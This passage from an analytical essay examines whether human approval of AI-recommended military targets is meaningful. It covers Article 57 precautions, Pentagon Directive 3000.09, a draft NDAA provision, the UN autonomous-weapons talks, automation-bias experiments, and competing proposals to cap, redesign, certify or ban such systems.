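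The committee applied this to a mistake that resembles the one at Minab. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had meant to hit a nearby Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. The committee advised against an investigation. It thought the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not face criminal charges when another agency had supplied the wrong information.

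Commanders at Minab could likewise argue that they relied on other people's work for the outdated entry on the school. But if CNN's sources are right, senior officers had received warnings that the intelligence was years old, which would make that reliance much harder to justify.

### What is feasible when the attacker sets the pace?

The usual definition of feasible precautions comes from a protocol on incendiary weapons, which describes them as those that are "practicable or practically possible taking into account all circumstances ruling at the time", including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain and several other states have said they read Article 57 the same way.

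Time pressure from the enemy clearly counts as a circumstance in judging what is feasible. If a rocket launcher will fire in two minutes, an hour of checking is not feasible. The definition of "feasible" does not address pressure that the attacker created, as when a headquarters plans 1,000 strikes for one day and gives its reviewers seconds to check each one.

On a narrow reading, what is feasible depends only on the reviewer's situation, so a reviewer with 18 seconds per file has to do only the checking that fits in that time. On a wider reading, the plan that left 18 seconds is also open to question. The wider reading fits the treaty better, because Article 57 applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. The narrow reading would also let an army reduce its duties by understaffing. An army that gave 1,000 files to two reviewers would owe each target less care than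 one that gave them to twenty.

The wider reading does not oblige commanders to wait until they are certain. Military considerations count too, and a simultaneous first strike may destroy launchers that would otherwise be scattered and used to kill people. The consequences of delay should be assessed for each target. Delaying an attack on a warehouse in the second week of a war may do almost no harm. At Minab, commanders could argue that delaying the attack on the whole missile base carried a risk, but that argument would be weaker for a single building on the site.

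### The reasonable commander

Courts judge such decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In the classic case, the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops devastate northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over this destruction because he had honestly judged it necessary from what he knew then.

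An officer who reads a convincing file that later turns out to be false can rely on this principle, but one who never opened the file is in a weaker position. In a 2003 judgment on the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". The tribunal was considering whether an attack would cause excessive civilian casualties, but the same reasoning suits verification. An officer who leaves a file unopened is hardly making reasonable use of the information available.

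The standard is less clear when the software does not display relevant information. In the fictional bakery strike described earlier, a recent image was on file but not on Lieutenant B's screen. Whether it was "available" to B depends on how easily B could have found it. The officer who approved the screen's design could certainly have made it easier to find.

The law does not specify how sure an attacker must be. Suppose the software gives a 90 percent chance that a man is a militant, and a two-minute check of his recent call records would show whether he still carries the phone. The officer must still make that check, because Article 57 requires every feasible check, however high the probability. If no further check is feasible, the officer has to decide whether a one-in-ten chance of killing a civilian leaves too much doubt to attack, and reasonable commanders could disagree about that.

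A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a crime. Under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, an attack on civilians or civilian objects is a war crime only if the attacker intentionally directed it at them. A careless approval can therefore put a state in breach of its obligations without making any individual a war criminal.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It also requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

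Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the office deliberately left out any requirement for a human in the loop. He describes appropriate judgement as an informed human decision that precedes the use of force and may come well before a machine finds a particular target.

Horowitz's examples show how early people can exercise that judgement. The Navy's Phalanx gun normally works under direct human control but, like the Patriot system, has an automatic mode for large raids. He says the commander exercises judgement by authorising the gun to defend the ship, and the operator does so by switching it to automatic mode. He also imagines a missile that uses computer vision to look for an enemy aircraft after launch, when nobody can overrule it. In that case, people exercise judgement when they authorise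 the use of force and launch the missile.

For the same reason, Horowitz writes, the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", which refers to the demand that people have enough information, time and authority to decide on the use of force. In the government's view, the phrase implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided missiles would not meet, let alone unguided ones. It makes an exception for nuclear weapons, and promised in a 2022 policy review to keep a human in the loop for them.

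This position is coherent for a missile fired at a bomber over the sea. Horowitz says that autonomy is easier to reconcile with accountability on a "cleaner" battlefield, and that judging whether an individual is a combatant would be harder for a machine. An approval given without reading the information would fail his test because it is not an informed decision. But the word "informed" comes from his explanation of the directive, and an auditor could not use the directive's own phrase to decide whether ten seconds or ten minutes was enough.

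The directive's strictest procedure applies to the weapon rather than the person. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend bases and ships are exempt from these extra reviews. The reviews can stop a badly designed weapon, but they happen too early to detect a crew that stops checking targets weeks into a war.

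Even these requirements would not apply to Lavender and Maven, because neither is a weapon. American policy is therefore most detailed about weapons that attack by themselves. It is much less detailed about the officer who approves a name or a building on a list, often in the crowded places where Horowitz thinks identification is hardest.

### The House provision

Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, would close that gap. It would require the Pentagon to revise the directive and related policies within a year of enactment to cover AI used for operational planning, target development, choosing weapons and recommending attacks.

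The new policies would sort systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of their use, and set requirements for each category. These would include "realistic and combat-effective requirements for operator intervention", ways to override the system, and training and operational testing in proportion to the risk. The Pentagon would not have to suspend any current operation or programme while it wrote the policies. It would report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

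Whether a reviewer could comply while approving something unread would depend on the rules the Pentagon wrote. Those rules could require reviewers to pass tests containing known errors, or they could require an override button and a training course. Either might count as "appropriate", the word the section uses in several of its requirements.

The preceding section of the same draft may make review harder. It would set a goal of making new AI models available on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Reviewers who had learned where one model goes wrong could be checking another's output a month later.

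Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, speaking to Air & Space Forces Magazine, offered a reason to regulate planning software separately. In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another as they work. Software may weigh the same factors, but a planner can hardly see how it reached its answer. If Clark is right, the person who approves the software's plan may have to make up for several checks that used to happen before the plan reached them. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favoured oversight by Congress but worried that lawmakers would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved.

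Section 1513 is not yet law. It was still in the bill that the committee approved in June, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. The House had also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill before sending the defence bill to the Senate. No agreed final text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so it is unknown whether the section will survive.

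Gillibrand's bill comes closer to describing a competent reviewer. Under the bill, Pentagon policy would allow AI to support decisions on the use of force, but AI "may not substitute for accountable human judgment". The accountable person would need training, information, the power to stop the system, and a procedure for passing doubtful outputs to others for review. An officer who never read the files would break that policy. But most of the bill's conditions require the officer to have these things, not to use them. The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its armed services committee in June.

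### The hearing in Congress

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. The hearing notice listed the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" as a concern and mentioned both autonomous weapons and decision-support software. The witnesses included Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

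According to Oliverio, the witnesses' warning about human approval reflected a concern that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. That concern directly challenges the assurance that a human approved each target. But the commission cannot advance legislation, so the warning created no duty for anyone who approves strikes.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The draft that its expert group discussed in 2026 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for measures against automation bias. This improves on requiring only human approval, because a person can approve without exercising judgement. But "context-appropriate" is no easier to measure than "appropriate", and the draft included no test of whether the measures against automation bias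 had worked.

The talks also leave out most of the software at issue. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. If a person approves every strike, a government can say that a human intervened and the rules for autonomous weapons do not apply. Approval by someone who clicked without reading anything could then exempt a targeting system from those rules, when it ought to prompt closer scrutiny of the system.

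In September the expert group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described as heavily watered down. Løvold works for an organisation that supports a treaty. The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide the next step. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention requires consensus, so any state can block a decision.

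By Løvold's account, the mandate weakened through the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The expert group will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners had counted 98 states that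 supported such negotiations or were open to them.

The conference's outcome places no new duty on the person who approves, and it does not settle what Article 57 requires of an officer with 300 recommendations to review before dawn. If Russia is right that existing law is enough, governments should be able to answer that question.

In a December 2024 resolution, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, which would include software that recommends targets. The resolution is not binding and does not specify what a reviewer must do.

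### Political promises

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support software. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They promise to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits, make judgements informed by the context and are less prone to automation bias. They also promise that personnel will take appropriate care.

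An officer who approved files without reading them would not be taking appropriate care, but a government could cite the officer's training certificate as proof that it had kept its promise under the declaration. Since training does not reliably prevent automation bias, a better promise would specify what share of errors trained officers should catch, a figure the declaration does not include.

The vaguest commitment came from the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to a Voice of America report that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" but did not explain what control requires.

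If Bessent's wording is accurate, an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it still counts as involved in every decision. Even a ban on such approvals would be hard for rival governments to enforce, because neither could see whether the other's officers were reading the recommendations.

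## Should approval be slowed, moved earlier or abandoned?

If reviewers catch few of a machine's errors, an army can try to make them catch more or stop relying on them. Many psychologists and designers want to improve the review. Others would demand strict human control by default and loosen it only for uses such as missile defence. Some think people should test a weapon thoroughly before a battle instead of supervising it during one. Campaigners want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, even if people supervise them well.

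### Repairing the review

The simplest fix is to cap the number of recommendations each reviewer receives. If a planned strike needs five minutes of review, a reviewer who does nothing else can handle 12 an hour. At the first-day rate in Iran, about 42 targets an hour, one stage of review would need four people on duty. Rejected targets would add to the load, but a large headquarters could provide the staff. Recommendations above the cap would have to wait, because approving them unread would defeat its purpose.

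A cap would probably help, but no published trial appears to have measured how it changes the catch rate. The nearest evidence comes from workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had marked, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make or concentrate on borderline cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, experts appeared to give an AI's advice more weight under time pressure. However, Ancker and colleagues found that workload had no effect on how doctors responded to alerts.

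Another repair is to have reviewers judge the evidence before they see the recommendation. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. People without help got 33 percent right, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49 percent. A third group, who could answer alone first and then consult ChatGPT, got 67 percent. The gain is large, but ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment does not show that judging first helps people catch a machine's errors. People in the third group also asked ChatGPT for help about twice as often, which may explain why they did better.

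Designers can also build an interface that interrupts quick acceptance. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others had to answer first, click to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

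| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forced check | 57% | 27% |

The forced checks more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. By a rough calculation, people with forced checks were about five percentage points less accurate when the AI was right, so with a more accurate AI the checks might lower overall accuracy. An army might accept lower accuracy if it considers carrying out a wrong strike much worse than blocking a sound one.

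The three kinds of forced check, including the 30-second wait, worked about equally well. Waiting for a suggestion may give people time to form their own view. The five-second pause that ARI proposes would come after the recommendation, when it is too late for that. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 recommendations also adds more than eight hours of staff time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that users often found the most effective forced checks frustrating or cumbersome, and hurried staff will look for ways round them.

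Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three kinds of forced check failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Judging whether a person is dangerous resembles vetting a name from Lavender more than choosing ingredients does. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced misplaced reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone. A link to last week's satellite image might meet that condition, but a list of the factors behind a score probably would not.

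Withholding advice can also mean that people never use it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared in 134 of 408 cases. Several participants who saw a recommendation that contradicted their first answer said it made them reconsider.

Reviewers also need an easy way to say that the evidence is insufficient. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent with it. When money depended on their accuracy, the rate with AI advice rose to only 7 percent. A targeting screen could make "send back for more evidence" as prominent as "approve".

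The evidence for training is weaker. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but it is unclear whether training was the reason. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, describes a study in which naval air-defence officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in realistic simulations. They favoured evidence that supported their conclusions, and experienced officers were as biased as trainees. Heller also cites research in which warning people about biases did little good. The workshop participants' preferences suggest that teaching reviewers the particular mistakes their software makes may work better, but this is untested in targeting.

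### Matching control to risk

In their 2019 report *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, international law professor Amoroso and philosopher of science Tamburrini reject a single standard of human control for every weapon. They want a person to be able to stop a malfunction from harming civilians, to be accountable for an unlawful attack, and to make the decision to kill as a moral agent. How much control this takes depends on the target, the place and the weapon.

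Amoroso and Tamburrini grade control on a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), Sharkey proposed replacing the labels "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" with levels of human supervision, to make clearer who is in command and who is responsible. The table gives their version, with the uses they would allow.

| Level | What the person does | Where it might be acceptable |
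|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Chooses among targets the program suggests | Everywhere |
| 3 | Approves a target the program has selected | Planned attacks on known military targets; attacks on people where no civilians are present |
| 4 | Watches and can veto | Defence against incoming missiles and shells |
| 5 | Nothing after activation | Almost nowhere |

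Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states could allow a lower level of control only by agreeing on a rule for a specific use. A weapon that searches an area for hours, learns, or works in a swarm would usually need stricter control because it is harder to predict. Their later article, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, compares this scheme with the ICRC's proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and permit the rest under conditions. The ICRC's rules might allow a weapon that neither scheme had foreseen to operate under supervision, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini's would require level 1 or 2 until states agreed otherwise.

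Britain's Brimstone missile is good evidence that a military can vary control in this way. With an early version, the operator could only choose an area, and the missile searched it for targets by itself. The British rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

In Gaza, the scheme would have ruled out what the officer B. described, which was approving names that software had selected (level 3) in a city full of civilians. The exception for planned attacks would not apply, because it assumes that people chose the target at the planning stage. Minab is a harder case because the strike on the school was a planned attack on a listed site. Level 3 would have been enough there, but somebody would have had to confirm that nothing had changed to make the attack unlawful. According to CNN's sources,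 commanders skipped that kind of check.

Like the loop labels, these levels describe a person's powers, not how the person uses them. A reviewer at level 2 can still pick the software's top suggestion every time. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that supervision of ever faster attacking weapons would leave "only the illusion of meaningful human control", so they also call for training and for explanations that operators can understand. They accept that some missile defence may be too fast for people to follow, and suggest displays that might use colours to show how closely an object resembles a known projectile. Such a display may help an operator spot a pattern of errors, but it will not give them time to stop a particular shot.

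### Deciding before the battle

Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who does not exist. Real soldiers are often tired, frightened, angry or biased. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. A soldier supervising a machine may also trust it too much, distrust it without reason, or stop paying attention. Heller expects these problems to grow as weapons become faster and more accurate.

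He would therefore have people make the important decisions before the fighting starts, when they have time to think. They would choose a lawful type of target and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. M. L. Cummings, who helped run the Tomahawk experiment, calls this "meaningful human certification". In practice, commanders would delegate authority to the machine in advance.

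The case for abandoning approval is strongest where approval would only be nominal. If an army admits that nobody will check a weapon's targets, it has a reason to test the weapon, limit where and for how long it operates, and name the commander who accepted its error rate. If officers sign for every target, the army can skip these steps and cite the signatures as proof of control. Maven, for example, does not have to pass the reviews that the Pentagon requires for some autonomous weapons.

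However, Heller's evidence does not show that reviewers are useless. His misidentification figure may show that a good machine could do better than a soldier, but judging the value of reviewers requires comparing a machine alone with the same machine plus a reviewer. Minab also gives reason to doubt that people judge much better when they have time, since reviewers missed the school even in peacetime. Testing has limits too. To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, an army would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake. An enemy could then make the result obsolete by changing its vehicles or tactics.

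Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a machine selects 1,000 targets and ten of them are wrong. Without review, nine of the mistakes would kill two civilians each, and the tenth would hit a school and kill 150. A reviewer misses the nine smaller mistakes, stops the strike on the school and wrongly blocks 20 sound strikes. Wrong decisions rise from ten to 29, so the reviewer has made the system less accurate, but 18 civilians die instead of 168.

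This argument for keeping a reviewer works only if people can recognise the gravest errors. They can probably recognise a playground in a recent photograph, but not that a militant has given his phone to his brother. Heller could also reply that software can look for playgrounds, and Palantir added automatic checks for inconsistent intelligence after Minab. A person is most useful for catching mistakes nobody thought to program a check for, which are also the hardest to include in a test.

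### Banning machines that target people

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots believes that better review would not make every weapon acceptable. In *Our policies*, it calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that would target people, "even when used with human control". Its briefing paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), argues that such weapons reduce people to data points, and that no machine can recognise someone as a human being or understand what it means to end a life, objections that greater accuracy would not answer.

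The campaign also makes a practical argument, quoting the ICRC's view that it is "difficult to envisage" combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. For example, the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded. An army may be able to fence civilians out of an area, but that does not help a sensor recognise that a soldier has surrendered.

Heller replies that a bomber pilot at 25,000 feet never sees the victims either, and that when a machine kills, the people who set its targeting rules have decided to kill. His strongest point is that if a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Campaigners can dispute that machines will become that reliable on a battlefield, but if machines do, those who base their case on dignity have to accept those deaths.

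Like the UN talks, the proposed ban appears to leave out software that only recommends targets. It covers weapons that, once activated, can apply force "without additional human approval", whereas Lavender scored people and officers approved the targets. In a November statement quoted by Løvold, the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, did name "AI in the targeting cycle" as a danger. A treaty could cover such cases by treating nominal approval as no approval, but states would then need to agree on how to detect nominal approval.

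Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed that November's UN conference launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones that can strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. A ban would be easier to agree on before armies depend on such weapons.

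### When is a second look worth two minutes?

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether a reviewer makes better decisions likely at the speed required. Suppose a second look takes two minutes and catches 30 percent of wrong targets. It is worth the delay if

e × c × H > (1 − e) × p × V

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the catch rate, H is the harm a wrong strike would do, p is the chance that the delay loses a sound target, and V is the harm that follows if the target is lost. The following figures are invented.

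| | Arms warehouse | Rocket launcher about to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 30% | 30% |
| Deaths from a wrong strike | 8 | 2 |
| Chance that the delay loses a sound target | 0.1% | 40% |
| Deaths if a sound target is lost | 5 | 3 |
| Expected deaths prevented by the second look | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Expected deaths caused by the delay | 0.005 | 1.14 |

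For 1,000 warehouses, the second look would take 33 hours of staff time. It would stop 15 of the 50 wrong strikes and save about 120 people, while about five people would die because of the delays. For 1,000 launchers, it would save about 30 people, but more than 1,100 would die because of the delays. Even a perfect reviewer would not justify the delay for launchers, because catching every error would save only 100 people.

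If a wrong strike and a lost target are equally harmful, the delay is worthwhile only when it loses fewer than about 1.6 percent of sound targets. If the machine is wrong 1 percent of the time, the limit falls to 0.3 percent. Review therefore justifies a delay less often as the machine improves, as Heller would expect. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer never rejects a sound target. Such a mistake does little harm if the target is a warehouse that someone can check again tomorrow, but may be irreversible if it is a launcher.

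The catch rate is the hardest of these numbers to obtain, but an army could estimate it by planting known errors in tests. Even if the rate is low, a commander must still take the second look at the warehouse, because Article 57 requires every feasible check.

### Does an opponent's speed leave a choice?

Adding two minutes to each review need not reduce the number of strikes, although armed forces often argue that they cannot slow down unless their opponents do. At 42 targets an hour, it adds 84 minutes of work every hour, which two more reviewers could do. Each strike happens two minutes later, and the opponent benefits only if the target moves or fires in that time.

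The argument is therefore strong for missile defence and for combat between drones, but weak for lists of buildings to bomb or of people to bomb in their homes. Heller expects fighting to become so fast that people can no longer control it. If he is right, more decisions will resemble the one about the launcher. Amoroso and Tamburrini also expect attacking weapons to outpace their supervisors, but they conclude that such weapons should be kept at the stricter levels. Their answer depends on rivals accepting the same limits, which Heller's answer assumes they are unwilling to do.

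### Who could have refused?

Better measurements would not settle the dispute about responsibility. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that after an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon, everyone from the programmer to the commander could plead that their role was limited and the machine unpredictable. A court might then find that nobody had the intent required for a crime. Heller thinks that critics greatly overstate this problem and that the people who programme and activate a weapon can be responsible for what it does.

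In Heller's system, a commander who doubts the weapon can refuse to activate it. Campaigners think that is not enough, because the commander never considers the particular person the machine kills. An officer who signs for a target without the time, information or freedom to refuse satisfies neither side, because that officer has not tested the machine or judged the target.
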